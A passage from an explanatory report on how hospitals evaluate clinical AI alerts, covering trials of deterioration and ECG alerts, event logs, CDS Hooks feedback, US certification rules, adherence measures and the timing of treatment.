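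A study is more useful when it reports which treatments the calls led to. *Effect of an automated notification system for deteriorating ward patients* (Subbe, Duller and Bellomo, 2017) examined a simpler system that sent abnormal vital signs from two British ward areas to a rapid-response team. Notifications rose from 405 to 524, and more of them led to fluids, antibiotics or drugs that open the airways. Deaths fell from 173 among 2,139 patients to 147 among 2,263. This was another before-and-after study, so its evidence on deaths has the same weakness, but other hospitals can see which treatments the team gave more often.

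Stanford Hospital used the same Epic index with a different pathway. In *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration*, a score of 65 sent an alert to the patient's nurse and physician, who were to hold a short structured meeting and go through a checklist. The researchers compared patients just above the threshold with patients just below it, who should otherwise be similar. The rate of care escalation was 10.4 percentage points lower with the alert.

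Those escalations included rapid-response activations, which the Stanford researchers counted as events to avoid. In New Jersey, an activation was the care that the alert was meant to trigger. The same index could therefore succeed by lowering activations in one hospital and raising them in another, and a reader who compared the two figures without knowing the pathways would mistake one hospital's success for failure.

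### An alert that asked doctors to pay attention

*AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial in Taiwan that randomised 15,965 patients of 39 physicians. A model used an ECG to estimate each patient's risk of death. If a patient in the alert group scored higher than 95% of a reference population, their physician received a text message. According to *Heart-Risk Model Saves Lives*, the model also scored the control group without sending alerts, so the researchers could compare high-risk patients in both groups.

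| | Alert | Control |
|---|---|---|
| All patients: died within 90 days | 3.6% | 4.3% |
| Share of patients flagged | 8.9% | 8.6% |
| Flagged patients: died within 90 days | 16% | 23% |
| Flagged patients: cardiac death | 0.2% | 2.4% |

The hazard ratio, which compares death rates over time, was 0.83 (95% confidence interval 0.70 to 0.99) for all patients and 0.69 (0.53 to 0.90) for flagged patients.

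The alert deliberately specified no test, treatment or time limit. Physicians received a message that the ECG indicated a high risk of mortality, with the request "Please intensively attend to patient's conditions" and a link to the ECG and the prediction, according to a website that reproduces the trial's registry entry (Syfrah, 2021). Chin Lin, who led the research, told Merschel (2023), in *Can EKGs read by AI save lives?*, that the researchers had not known what doctors should do after such an alert, so they asked doctors to take it seriously and choose the care themselves.

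It is much less clear what the doctors then did. The registry entry lists heart-rhythm drugs, electrolyte tests and cardiac examinations as outcomes to measure. In their abstract, Lin and colleagues report that flagged patients in the alert group received more intensive care than those in the control group. They write that exactly how the alert reduced deaths is still to be explained.

Deaths among flagged patients fell by about 7 percentage points and cardiac deaths by 2.2, so roughly two-thirds of the reduction came from non-cardiac causes. This is more consistent with a general increase in attention than with a specific heart treatment.

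Rohan Khera, a Yale cardiologist who took no part in the trial, similarly told Merschel that the benefit may have come from clinicians spending more time with some patients and testing them more. Lin told Merschel that patients with less obvious signs of illness benefited most, because the alert led doctors to re-evaluate them. This suggests that the AI's choice of patients mattered too. Both explanations could be correct. Researchers could find out what the AI's choice contributed by adding a group of physicians who receive the same message about patients selected by an ordinary early-warning score.

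Another hospital could copy the message and the threshold, and could train a similar model from the published code, though Lin and colleagues keep their own model's weights private. It could not copy the judgement of the trial's 39 physicians or the intensive care beds available to them. The trial is good evidence that the alert reduced deaths where the researchers tested it, but much weaker evidence that it would do so in a hospital whose doctors responded differently. An independent repetition would be valuable, particularly because 13 of the 16 authors may profit from the system's use outside Taiwan's military hospitals.

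RWJBarnabas Health can use its New Jersey study to tell another hospital whom to alert and at what score. But the study lacked the randomised comparison that Lin and colleagues had, so its researchers cannot be sure how many lives the alert saved. Lin and colleagues cannot tell another hospital what its doctors should do when the message arrives.

### The argument over tight and loose protocols

Supporters of a tight protocol want every flagged patient to receive the same intervention within the same time. If patients then do better than a fair comparison group, readers know which care to credit and other hospitals know what to repeat. If patients do no better, the evaluators can't blame the failure on doctors who ignored the alert.

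*Randomized Controlled Trials Evaluating Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Care* describes a trial of a heart-attack alert in 43,234 patients. The AI checked ECGs for signs of a blocked coronary artery, for which the established emergency treatment is to open the artery with a balloon. Among emergency patients, the median time from arrival to the balloon was 82 minutes with the alert and 96 without it. Because the alert leads to an established treatment, another hospital that offers that treatment knows which delay to try to shorten.

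One argument against tight protocols is that the AI makes mistakes. Suppose an alert flags 100 patients, of whom 20 have sepsis, a share within the range that Wong and colleagues found for Epic's sepsis model. If the alert triggered antibiotics automatically, all 100 patients would get them, including the 80 who don't need them. If doctors reviewed each case first, they might correctly decline treatment for 60 of those 80 but wrongly decline it for 3 of the 20 with sepsis.

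The review spares 60 patients an unnecessary drug and leaves 3 with untreated sepsis. If L is the average harm of withholding a needed treatment and H the average harm of giving an unneeded one, automatic treatment is better only when

3 × L > 60 × H, or L > 20 × H.

With these numbers, missing one case of sepsis would have to do more than 20 times as much harm as one unnecessary course of antibiotics to justify automation. This calculation ignores the delay that review causes for the 17 patients whom the doctors do treat, and including it would favour automation. For a call to a rapid-response team, H is mainly the staff's time, so automation is easier to justify. It would be harder to justify for a drug with dangerous side effects, or if the doctors made fewer wrong refusals.

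The other objection is that enforcing adherence can mean measuring a policy that nobody will run. In the notation of Yang and colleagues, such a trial estimates the value of g1, in which clinicians always follow the recommendation and patients always receive the care. If doctors may override the alert and the pharmacy sometimes runs late, the hospital will get g4 instead. The g1 result can still show whether the recommended care is worth giving, but it does not predict the benefit of switching on the alert. The objection no longer holds if the hospital intends to automate the action, because patients will then get something close to enforced delivery.

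The two sides are partly arguing about different steps. The specification for the surgical ward strictly sets who responds and by when, and it requires a bedside examination and a recorded decision, but it leaves the choice to treat with the doctor. A hospital can repeat that arrangement closely without forcing anyone to give a drug the patient does not need.

### What to standardise and what to record

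Evaluators can standardise whatever must be equal for the comparison and record whatever they leave to the clinician. What must be equal depends on the question. To compare two AI models, they should give clinicians the same display, deadlines, staff and authority to decline under both. Otherwise a model with opt-out orders could beat a better model with opt-in orders because more of its recommendations took effect. To compare opt-in with opt-out orders, they should keep the model and threshold the same and change only the default.

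Doctors who have the same authority to decline either model's recommendations may still decline one model's more often. They ought to do so if that model raises more false alarms. Evaluators who forced the two acceptance rates to match would hide this fault and might expose patients to unnecessary treatment.

Evaluators need a record of each decision left to the clinician and of the care that followed. They need the fullest record for an alert as open as the one in Taiwan, because the message doesn't specify a treatment. Before the trial begins, researchers could list the likely responses, such as transfer to intensive care, an echocardiogram, a new drug or more frequent observations. They could then count and time these responses for flagged patients in both groups.

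## Recording whether the recommended care was given

When clinicians can decline a recommendation, evaluators have to find out what the clinician decided for each patient and whether the patient then received the recommended care. They can do this with an event log that lists what happened after each alert, who did it and when. Most hospitals already store much of this information, but in separate systems that serve other purposes.

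### Nine entries for each alert

The table lists each log entry for the 67-year-old woman on the surgical ward, the system that would usually hold it, and what tends to go wrong with it.

| Entry | Her log | Usual electronic source | Typical gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output produced | 02:15, score crosses the threshold | Log of the server that runs the model | The server keeps only the latest score, or omits the AI version |
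| Output shown | 02:15, pop-up and phone message | Alert log of the record system | The message left the system, but perhaps nobody was looking at the screen |
| Alert opened | 02:40, nurse | Audit log of who opened what | A colleague was using the nurse's login |
| Alert answered | 02:42, nurse confirms she is calling the doctor | Stored response to the alert | An ignored alert leaves no entry, and a click may only have cleared the screen |
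| Decision | 03:05, doctor records "treat" | A form attached to the alert | Many hospitals have no such form |
| Order | 03:20, intravenous antibiotic | Electronic prescribing system | The doctor ordered the drug by phone, or for a different infection |
| Delivery | 04:10, first dose | Drug administration record, ideally with a barcode scan | The nurse enters the dose later from memory |
| Completed pathway | Yes, every step on time | Calculated from the other entries | One missing entry looks like a missed step |
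| Reason for deviation | None needed | Menu of reasons, or the clinical notes | No option fits, or the reason is somewhere in free text |

Each entry also needs identifiers for the patient and the alert, and the versions of the AI and the pathway in use at the time. Without the alert's identifier, evaluators may not know which of two alerts in one night led to the antibiotic.

Yang and colleagues point out that if a log records only that a recommendation appeared on the screen, it is uncertain whether the clinician used it. A record that the clinician reviewed the recommendation before choosing a treatment is better evidence of use, even if she kept to her original plan.

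Yang and colleagues note that hospitals often don't record the decision separately, even when they log use of the model. Without that entry, a doctor's refusal and a failed delivery look the same. The specification for the surgical ward avoids this by having the doctor record "treat" or "do not treat".

Evaluators should also distinguish "no record" from "not done". Suppose that of 100 patients flagged for suspected sepsis, 70 have a recorded antibiotic dose, 20 stayed on the ward without one, and 10 moved to an intensive care unit that keeps its own drug records. Between 70% and 80% received the antibiotic. Counting the ten as untreated would give 70%, which is probably too low because the unit is likely to treat suspected sepsis.

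### How CDS Hooks reports a clinician's response

Some AI tools run outside the hospital's record system, so their developers don't automatically learn what clinicians did with a recommendation. *CDS Hooks*, a technical standard from HL7, which sets formats for exchanging health data, includes a way to send this information back. The current version, 2.0.1, is a standard for trial use.

The exchange starts when a clinician does something in the patient's record, such as opening it or signing an order. The record system sends a request to the AI service, which returns a "card" with information or a suggested action. After the clinician responds, the record system can send the service a feedback message with the card's identifier, the outcome ("accepted" or "overridden") and the time of the response. For an accepted card, the message also identifies the suggestion the clinician chose. A clinician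 who overrides a card may be able to pick a reason from a list or type one, but the standard does not require a reason.

If a clinician ignores a card, the record system sends no message, partly because the clinician might still act on it later. Suppose a service sends 100 cards, and clinicians accept 30, override 20 and ignore 50. The feedback messages would show an acceptance rate of 60% (30 of 50), although clinicians accepted only 30% of the cards. The service can find the 50 cards without a response by checking the messages against its own list of cards sent, but it can't tell whether a clinician ignored a card or the record system never displayed it.

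The feedback message has no standard field for the patient, the user or the AI version, so the service has to store these details when it sends the card and match them to the message later. One card can lead to several messages, so counting messages doesn't give the number of patients.

Nor does the message show whether the patient received the treatment that the clinician accepted.

Feedback is also optional. The standard recommends that record systems be able to send it and lets AI services choose whether to support it. Cardon (2019), in *Hook-response*, asked other developers how a service could learn what a user had done with a suggestion. One replied that the standard had once included a channel for such data. The channel was removed in 2018, reportedly because AI services weren't using it, and HL7 later brought it back as feedback messages. A draft of the standard, HL7's *StructureDefinition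 CDSHooksFeedback definitions*, still allows only the two outcomes, so ignored cards would still go unreported.

### The American rule on feedback data

The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), a US federal agency, certifies electronic record systems. Certification is voluntary for developers, but hospitals need certified systems to take part in some Medicare programmes. According to a proposed rule in the Federal Register (2025), 96% of hospitals reported having a certified system in 2021.

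The certification criterion in ONC's *Decision support interventions* (2025) requires decision support systems to make feedback data available for export, including at least the intervention, the action taken, any user feedback, the user's identity, the date and the location. Clinicians can agree with the developer on the range of actions to record, according to ONC's *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024).

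However, this requirement does not cover most clinical AI. Alabama HIMSS's *Healthcare Reform*, from a regional health IT society, explains that it applies only to "evidence-based" decision support, which excludes predictive tools. eCFR's *Health Information Technology Standards, Implementation Specifications, and Certification Criteria and Certification Programs* (2026), the government's online edition of the regulations, defines a predictive tool as one that derives relationships from training data and produces an output such as a prediction or recommendation. A machine-learning sepsis model fits that definition, so the requirement does not guarantee feedback data for it. The requirement does guarantee feedback data for a fixed rule that a hospital committee takes from a guideline, such as an alert for a high temperature with a fast pulse, because such a rule is not a predictive tool.

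The minimum export would also contain too little for an event log, since it need not include the patient or the time of day. Developers may rely on users to volunteer the data. Ontada's *Submit feedback on Clinical Decision Support (CDS)* describes how users of the iKnowMed record system open a menu, choose a feedback form, answer its questions and submit it. An export of these forms covers only the alerts that users chose to comment on.

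The criterion is about to change. ONC scheduled its final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), for publication on 28 October 2026, and most of it takes effect 60 days later, on 27 December. Pennic (2026) reports in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* that the rule removes 14 certification criteria and ends the requirement for "model cards", information sheets about AI tools. The model cards and the feedback export belong to the same criterion, so a hospital that depends on the export should check the revised wording.

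A newer criterion, ONC's *§170.315(j)(20) Workflow triggers for decision support interventions*, refers directly to CDS Hooks 2.0.1. It lists functions for sending requests and displaying the responses, but not for sending feedback. A hospital that wants a full event log for an AI would do better to specify the entries in its contract with the vendor than to rely on certification.

### One trial, five different rates

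Even with a complete log, the result depends on what the evaluators count. *Generating evidence using electronic alerts during routine care* (Chen, Higgins and colleagues, 2026) reports on the THIRST trial at University College Hospital in London. A simple rule, not AI, triggered the trial's alerts. If a patient received more than one intravenous dose of furosemide (a drug that removes excess fluid) within 48 hours of admission, a pop-up invited the prescribing clinician to enrol the patient. The trial then randomly assigned enrolled patients to drink at most one litre a day or as much as they liked.

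Clinicians could answer each invitation to enrol a patient with "Yes", "No" or "Dismiss". "Yes" and "No" stopped further invitations for that patient, while "Dismiss" let them reappear until 48 hours after admission. Clinicians enrolled 23 of 145 eligible patients, declined to enrol 28, and put off the decision on the other 94 until the 48 hours ran out.

| Question | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
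| How often did an alert lead to enrolment? | 23 of 1,191 alerts | 2% |
| How many of the clinicians who saw an alert enrolled anyone? | At most 23 of 216 clinicians | At most 11% |
| How many eligible patients joined the trial? | 23 of 145 patients | 16% |
| When clinicians gave a definite answer, how often was it "Yes"? | 23 of 51 patients | 45% |
| How many eligible patients joined and had a monitoring order that a nurse acknowledged? | 12 of 145 patients | 8% |

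The 2% depends heavily on how often the software repeated the alert. A patient contributed one alert if the doctor agreed at once, but could contribute a dozen if doctors kept clicking "Dismiss". Alerts were more frequent than the researchers expected, so they removed one of the two triggers after 20 days, and the median fell from 12 alerts per patient to 6. Such a change can double the rate per alert even if clinicians are no more willing to enrol patients.

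The 45% has the opposite fault, because it leaves out the 94 patients for whom nobody gave a definite answer. An evaluation of a sepsis alert should normally count patients, starting from each patient's first alert, because the aim is to treat patients. The number of alerts is still useful for measuring the burden on staff. On days when clinicians saw a THIRST alert, they also saw a median of 28 unrelated alerts.

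After enrolment, the doctor had to order monitoring of the patient's fluid balance, and a nurse had to acknowledge the order. Doctors placed the order for 18 of the 23 patients, and nurses acknowledged it for 12 of those 18, but neither the order nor the acknowledgement shows how much the patient drank.

Over 48 hours, nurses charted a median of 1,168 mL of fluid for patients with the restriction and 650 mL for patients without it, a difference consistent with chance. They also made more chart entries for the restricted group, a median of seven per patient compared with four, and Chen and colleagues suspect that this explains the higher volume. Dividing the median volumes by the median numbers of entries gives roughly 165 mL per entry in both groups, which fits their explanation.

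An AI alert could distort records in the same way. If it prompts nurses to document care more fully, wards where the alert is visible will appear to deliver more care than wards where the alert is hidden, even when patients receive the same care. Evaluators can reduce this risk by using entries that staff make in the same way on all wards, such as barcode scans of drugs. Chen and colleagues recommend scheduled measurements for data that staff enter by hand.

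### Agreement, adherence and influence

Evaluators who have no record of clinicians' decisions may count a treatment that matches the recommendation as adherence. Yang and colleagues use a simple model to show why a match differs from adherence. In the model, every clinician considers the recommendation, and α and β are the adherence and execution rates defined earlier. The treatment can match the recommendation because the decision follows the recommendation and the treatment follows the decision, or because both steps fail and the failures cancel out.

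P(A = R, given M = 1) = αβ + (1 − α)(1 − β)

With α = 0.8 and β = 0.9, this gives 0.72 + 0.02 = 0.74. Adherence is 80%, but recommendation–treatment agreement is 74%.

The 0.02 includes patients who receive an antibiotic although the doctor decided against it. Yang and colleagues say they included this possibility only to illustrate the mathematics. It should be rare on a real ward. If it never happens, and if α and β apply equally to patients for whom the AI recommends treatment, agreement among those patients is αβ, or 72%.

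An evaluator can't infer adherence from agreement. A hospital with α = 0.9 and β = 0.8 also has 74% agreement, but its main problem is delivering the drugs that doctors have decided to give. Managers who knew only the 74% could not tell whether to talk to the doctors or restock the drug cupboard.

Adherence can overstate the AI's effect, because doctors would have treated some of the patients anyway. Suppose 70 of 100 flagged patients receive antibiotics when the alert is visible, and 55 of 100 comparable patients receive them when the same AI version runs silently. The alert added about 15 treatments per 100 patients, so crediting it with all 70 would overstate its effect almost fivefold.

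With only 100 patients in each group, the 95% confidence interval for that difference runs from about 2 to 28 patients. The 15 is also a net figure. The alert might have led doctors to treat 20 more patients while 5 others went untreated because staff were busy answering alerts.

The comparison is fair only if the two groups are alike, and the surest way to make them alike is to randomly assign wards or patients to visible or silent alerts rather than compare one period with the next. Evaluators should select patients in both groups by the first time their score crosses the threshold, because treatment after a visible alert can change later scores.

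In the EAGLE trial of electrocardiograms, about 50 of every 100 flagged patients in the alert group had a heart scan. By the same reasoning, showing the AI result accounted for only 11 or 12 of those scans, and the other three-quarters or so would probably have happened without the alert.

### Scoring a pathway with several steps

The sepsis pathway includes several actions, so evaluators need a rule for combining them into a score. This example uses five steps, listed in their intended order: the nurse opens the alert, repeats the vital signs and takes blood cultures, the doctor decides to treat, and the nurse gives the antibiotic. The table shows four invented patients, each scored in three ways.

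| What happened | All-or-nothing | Share of steps done | Departures from the intended sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient 1: all five steps in order | Complete | 100% | 0 |
| Patient 2: no repeat vital signs | Incomplete | 80% | 1 |
| Patient 3: no antibiotic | Incomplete | 80% | 1 |
| Patient 4: all five steps, but cultures after the antibiotic | Complete | 100% | 2 |

All-or-nothing scoring is easy to explain, but the completion rate falls as the pathway gets longer. If staff carry out each of five steps for 90% of patients, and omissions are independent, only 59% of patients receive all five. With ten steps, only 35% would receive all ten. Two hospitals with equally reliable staff could therefore report very different completion rates if one has a longer pathway.

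The share of steps avoids that problem but treats every step as equally important. Patients 2 and 3 both score 80%, although only one of them received the antibiotic.

Neither method shows that patient 4's cultures were taken after the antibiotic instead of before it. An antibiotic can stop bacteria from growing in a later culture, so the doctors may never learn which drug would work best. Evaluators can detect this kind of error with conformance checking, which compares the event log with a model of the pathway. The model sets out every permitted sequence, including the one in which the doctor records "do not treat" and no antibiotic follows. Software finds the permitted sequence closest to the patient's log, then counts the steps that are missing and the steps that occurred out of place. It counts two departures for patient 4, because the log has no cultures before the antibiotic and has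 cultures after it.

Mannhardt and Blinde (2017), in *Analyzing the Trajectories of Patients with Sepsis using Process Mining*, used conformance checking to compare the event logs of 1,050 patients with signs of sepsis at a Dutch hospital against sepsis guidelines, including time limits for antibiotics and for a lactate test. The study involved no AI alert. They learned that data problems often come to light only during the analysis, so the checking has to proceed in rounds. For example, an apparent departure from the guidelines may turn out to be a nurse's late entry.

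A simple count of departures also has a weakness, because it ranks patient 4 below patient 3, who never received the antibiotic. Evaluators could give the antibiotic more weight, provided they choose the weights before seeing the data. A simpler option is to report the share of patients who received the antibiotic on time as the main result, then list the departures by type so that staff can see what to fix.

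The THIRST researchers combined completeness and speed in one scale from 0 to 6. A patient scored 0 if there was no sign that staff had acted on the assigned treatment, and 6 if both doctor and nurse had acknowledged the monitoring order within 12 hours. This scale makes patients easy to rank, but a hospital could not tell from an average score of 3 which step to improve.

### Judging whether an override was right

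The reason for an override can show which step of the pathway failed. CDS Hooks gives "Patient refused" and "Contraindicated" as examples of reasons a service might offer. A doctor whose patient refuses the drug may have agreed with the recommendation, in which case the failure lies in execution. A doctor who considers the drug dangerous for the patient has rejected the recommendation. A hospital could add a third reason, "Already treated", for patients who received the recommended care before the alert. The AI service receives all three responses as "overridden", and an evaluator who ignored the reasons would count all three as non-adherence.

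Chen and colleagues did not investigate why clinicians declined to enrol patients, in order to minimise disruption. Twelve of the 28 patients whom clinicians declined to enrol had acute kidney injury, compared with 4 of the 23 whom they enrolled. No difference between the groups was statistically significant after correction for the many characteristics compared. Some clinicians may have feared that drinking less would harm the kidneys, but this can't be confirmed because the study did not record their reasons.

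A recorded reason isn't proof either, since a busy clinician may pick the first option on the list. Two clinicians who did not treat the patient can independently judge whether an override was right, using only the information available at the time of the decision. They should not know the outcome, because a patient who later turned out to have sepsis may have shown no clear sign of it at 03:05, and a patient who recovered untreated may have been lucky. A third clinician can settle disagreements. If the first two often disagree, evaluators should report that too, because many of the overrides were probably close calls.

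The reviewers also need a sample of accepted recommendations. In the previous section's invented example, doctors treated 37 of 100 flagged patients, of whom only 17 had sepsis. They declined to treat the other 63, correctly in 60 cases. So 95% of the overrides were right, compared with 46% of the acceptances. A review of the overrides alone would have missed the 20 unnecessary courses of antibiotics. If a manager had pushed the doctors to follow more than 37% of the recommendations, most of the additional treatment would also have been unnecessary.

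Those percentages are based on the final diagnosis, which the doctors did not know when they decided whether to treat. Reviewers who see only what the doctors knew at the time might consider some of the 20 unnecessary treatments reasonable. It is fairer to judge a doctor on that information, but the final diagnosis is more useful for deciding whether the alert threshold is too low.

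## Measuring time to treatment

An event log records a time for each step from the AI's output to the treatment. To measure time to treatment, an evaluator must choose which step starts the clock, which step stops it and where each timestamp comes from. The evaluator must also decide how to count patients who never receive the treatment and how to summarise the times for a whole group. Some of these choices can reverse the ranking of two AI versions.

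### Choosing the clock start

Sepsis shows how hard it can be to say when the clock should start. American hospitals must report SEP-1, a quality measure of whether patients with severe sepsis received a set of tests and treatments within three and six hours of "time zero". To find time zero, a reviewer searches the patient's record for three things within a six-hour window: a note that a clinician suspects infection, at least two general signs of inflammation such as fever or a fast pulse, and at least one sign of a failing organ. Time zero is when the last of the three appears. A clinician's note that the patient has severe sepsis can also set time zero.

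In *Variability in determining sepsis time zero and bundle compliance rates*, Rhee, Brown and colleagues (2018) gave each of 80 cases from three hospitals to that hospital's official reviewer and to two clinicians with an hour's training in the rules.

| All three reviewers agreed on time zero | Cases |
|---|---|
| To within a minute | 29 of 80 (36%) |
| To within an hour | 47 of 80 (59%) |
| To within three hours | 54 of 80 (68%) |
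| To within a minute, sepsis on the day of admission | 25 of 55 (45%) |
| To within a minute, sepsis later in the stay | 4 of 25 (16%) |

The official reviewers judged that 24% of the cases met the measure. The figure was 11% using only the judgments of the stricter clinician at each hospital. Agreement was worst for patients who developed sepsis after admission, the patients a ward alert is meant to find.

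*Inter-rater Agreement for Abstraction of the Early Management Bundle, Severe Sepsis/Septic Shock* (2018) reports a larger comparison with a similar result. A lead reviewer rechecked 580 cases that local hospitals had already reviewed. The reviewer and the hospitals disagreed most often about when severe sepsis began, in 60 cases. After the recheck, the average change in a hospital's monthly compliance ranged from a 49% decrease to a 40% increase.

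Using software to find the clock start can reduce such disagreement, but some definitions it can apply depend on the care under study. *Sepsis Prediction Model for Determining Sepsis vs SIRS, qSOFA, and SOFA* starts the clock 15 minutes before a clinician orders a blood culture or an antibiotic. Suppose that without an alert, a doctor orders cultures at 11:00 and the patient receives an antibiotic at 12:00. With an alert, both happen two hours earlier. Time to treatment is 75 minutes in both cases, because the alert moved the clock start and the treatment earlier by the same amount.

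The definition in *Subtle variation in sepsis-III definitions markedly influences predictive performance* dates suspected infection from blood cultures and antibiotics together, and requires at least two antibiotic doses. That may be reasonable for studying prediction, but it would cause a worse problem in a study of delays, because a patient who never received antibiotics would have no start time and would be left out.

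Starting the clock late can also exclude patients who received prompt care. *Impact of intravenous push antibiotics on sepsis management* measured time from the identification of sepsis and excluded 72 of 1,036 emergency visits because the antibiotic was given before that point.

Measuring from arrival at the emergency department avoids most of these difficulties. Staff usually record arrival time very accurately because they register the patient's insurance details and assess urgency at that point, according to *Length of stay as quality indicator in emergency departments*, an analysis of a German registry. *Optimal timing of antibiotics administration for sepsis or septic shock* measured from triage, the first assessment of urgency, because old records did not reliably show when clinicians recognized the condition. However, the interval then includes time when nobody could yet have known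 that the patient had sepsis. This makes the care look slower, but it affects all AI versions equally if their patients are alike.

### Why the alert is a poor clock start for comparing versions

The specification for the surgical ward counts every time limit from the alert. This is the right starting point for checking whether staff kept to the pathway, since they can't respond to an alert before it appears, but the wrong one for comparing two AI versions that alert at different times.

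Suppose a patient arrives at 08:00. Version 1 would alert at 10:00 and lead to treatment at 10:50. Version 2 would alert at 09:00 and lead to treatment at 10:20.

| Interval | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival to alert | 120 minutes | 60 minutes |
| Alert to treatment | 50 minutes | 80 minutes |
| Arrival to treatment | 170 minutes | 140 minutes |

Version 2 looks 30 minutes slower when time is counted from the alert, although the patient receives treatment 30 minutes earlier. The earlier alert may itself cause the slower response, because a patient who looks less ill at 09:00 may seem less urgent to the nurse. A vendor could shorten the measured time from alert to treatment by raising the alert threshold, so that the AI alerts only when the patient is obviously ill and staff are about to act anyway.

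The clock should therefore start at an event whose timing no version can affect. For emergency patients this is arrival. For a ward patient who arrived days earlier, evaluators could use the first set of vital signs that meets a fixed rule, such as the temperature and heart rate recorded at 02:00 for the 67-year-old woman. But a visible alert may lead nurses to check patients more often and so find abnormal signs sooner. Restricting the rule to observations scheduled at the same hours on every ward prevents these extra checks from starting the clock earlier.

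Another option for ward patients is to run both versions on everyone, show staff only the assigned one, and start the clock at the first alert from either version. In the example, the clock starts at 09:00 for both versions, and the times to treatment are 110 and 80 minutes. Neither version has shown staff anything about the patient before then, so the choice of version cannot have changed the patient's care in response to an alert. However, the start time depends on which two versions are compared. If a third version alerts at 08:30, evaluators have to recalculate every interval.

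A comparison with no alert raises a similar problem, because the control patients have no alert from which to count. The ALERT trial solved this by counting from a hypothetical date. *A Randomized Trial Evaluating Automated Notifications for the Identification and Treatment* (Batchelor, Lindman and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial's design. Software searched heart ultrasound reports for patients who had a serious valve disease (a narrowed aortic valve or a leaking mitral valve) and no specialist care arranged. The researchers randomly assigned clinicians to receive either a message with treatment recommendations about each such patient or no message.

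The clock started on the date the message "goes out or would go out". Each hospital site set a delay of one to five days after the scan, or after discharge for patients scanned as inpatients, and applied the same delay to both groups. At a site with a three-day delay, the clock for a patient scanned as an outpatient on 1 March started on 4 March, whether or not the clinician received a message. A valve procedure on 3 April fell on day 30 in either group. If the researchers had counted from the scan for control patients and from the message for the alert group, time to treatment would have looked up to five days shorter in the alert group even if the alerts had no effect.

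Even this clock would not suit every question. A hospital deciding whether to send the message one day or five days after the scan should count from the scan, because counting from the message would hide the four-day difference.

### Choosing the clock stop

Time to treatment can end when a doctor orders the treatment, when the patient starts to receive it or when the treatment is complete. The order is the easiest to time, because the doctor enters it on a computer, but the patient may still have a long wait afterward. *The Association Between Antibiotic Delay Intervals and Hospital Mortality* (2021) covers 24,093 emergency visits for suspected sepsis at 12 American hospitals. The median wait from order to antibiotic was 0.6 hours, and a quarter of patients waited at least 1.2 hours.

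Stopping the clock at the order also favours an AI version that pre-fills the order. Suppose version 1 pre-fills antibiotic orders and version 2 does not. Doctors order the antibiotic 20 minutes after the clock starts with version 1 and 30 minutes after with version 2, but patients receive the first dose after 70 minutes with version 1 and 65 minutes with version 2. Stopping at the order would make version 1 look faster, even though its patients wait five minutes longer for the drug. Only the drug can treat the infection, so for an antibiotic it is better to stop the clock when the first dose starts.

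The time of completion matters when a treatment takes a long time or has no value until it is finished. In the study of emergency antibiotics that excluded early treatments, patients whose nurses injected the drug directly started it a median of 99 minutes after sepsis was identified, compared with 132 minutes for patients who received it as an infusion from a small bag. An injection also finishes sooner, so the gap in when patients had the full dose was larger than the gap in start times. For a scan, the useful time to record is when the result reaches a clinician who can act on it. For a call to the rapid-response team, it is when the team arrives at the bedside. ALERT counted valve procedures and patients' visits to a valve specialist, so a referral that led to no visit did not count.

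### How accurate hospital timestamps are

A drug record may contain both the time the nurse gave the dose and the time the nurse entered it. *Challenges and Recommendations for Electronic Health Records Data Extraction and Preparation* gives the example of a nurse who enters a wound observation at 10:13 and estimates that it took place at 8:20. An evaluator who extracted the entry time would place the observation almost two hours late, and the other time is still an estimate.

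*Differences in Documented and Actual Medication Administration Time in the Emergency Department* (2021) measured such errors by comparing observed and recorded drug administration times for 34 patients. The median difference was 6 minutes, and the difference exceeded 15 minutes for 9 patients (26.5%). Differences tended to be larger for sicker patients, who are also most likely to set off an alert. The exact percentages are uncertain because the study included only 34 patients from one department.

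A six-minute recording error can change the result when evaluators apply a time limit. The woman on the surgical ward received her first dose five minutes before the limit, so her case would have counted as a failure if the nurse had recorded the dose six minutes late.

Recorded times are much more accurate when staff enter them promptly. Bradley, Barbosa and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Humans in Data Gathering*, watched nurses record six events, such as the first incision, during operations at a children's hospital. Of 1,217 recorded times, 17% were wrong by more than a minute. The error rate was 1.3% when nurses recorded the event at once, 27% when they recorded it up to 10 minutes later, and 38% after more than 20 minutes.

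Timestamp errors can partly cancel out across a large group but still make individual times inaccurate. In *Accuracy of staff-initiated emergency department tracking system timestamps* (2008), the median staff entry was 1.8 minutes earlier than the time an observer recorded, and the middle half of the errors ranged from about 31 minutes early to 3 minutes late. A median time based on thousands of such entries might be usable, but the share of patients treated within an hour would be much less reliable.

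Observers can also be wrong. *Discrepancies between Retrospective Review of “Real-Time” Electronic Health Record Documentation* (Morris, Couperus and colleagues, 2023) studied 52 cardiac arrests in an intensive care unit. Observers reported adrenaline within five minutes in 90% of cases, while the electronic record showed it in 81%. The observers were nurses who took part in the resuscitation and could correct what they saw as mistakes in the record, so either figure could be closer to the truth.

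Automatic sources avoid late entry but have other faults. *Evaluating the Impact of a Point-of-Care Cardiometabolic Clinical Decision Support Tool* compared audit-log times with an observer's at 101 clinic visits, and the average differences were no more than about a minute. However, an audit log records only what people do on the computer, so it can time the opening of an alert but not an injection. An infusion pump can record when a drug was started, but its data don't always identify the patient. According to *Integrating and Evaluating the Data Quality and Utility of Smart Pump Information*, 29% to 34% of the pump data were unusable because details of the patient or drug were missing.

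The clocks may be set to different times. If the AI server's clock runs four minutes fast and the drug cabinet's clock is correct, every interval measured from the first to the second is four minutes too short. Goodwin, Eytan and colleagues (2022), in *Timing errors and temporal uncertainty in clinical databases*, recommend synchronising all clocks with one master clock and searching the data for impossible sequences. They cite an Australian treatment service where such a search found that 8.9% of admissions had a start time after the end time. They also describe how people round times to the nearest 5, 10 or 15 minutes, so if many doses are recorded exactly on the hour, their times may have been rounded.

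Timestamp errors do the most harm to a comparison of AI versions when they differ between groups. If nurses on wards with a visible alert record doses immediately and nurses on the other wards record them ten minutes late, the alert will appear to shorten time to treatment by ten minutes even if patients in both groups are treated equally quickly. Evaluators can use the same timestamp source in both groups and have an observer time a sample of doses in each.

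### Patients who never receive the treatment

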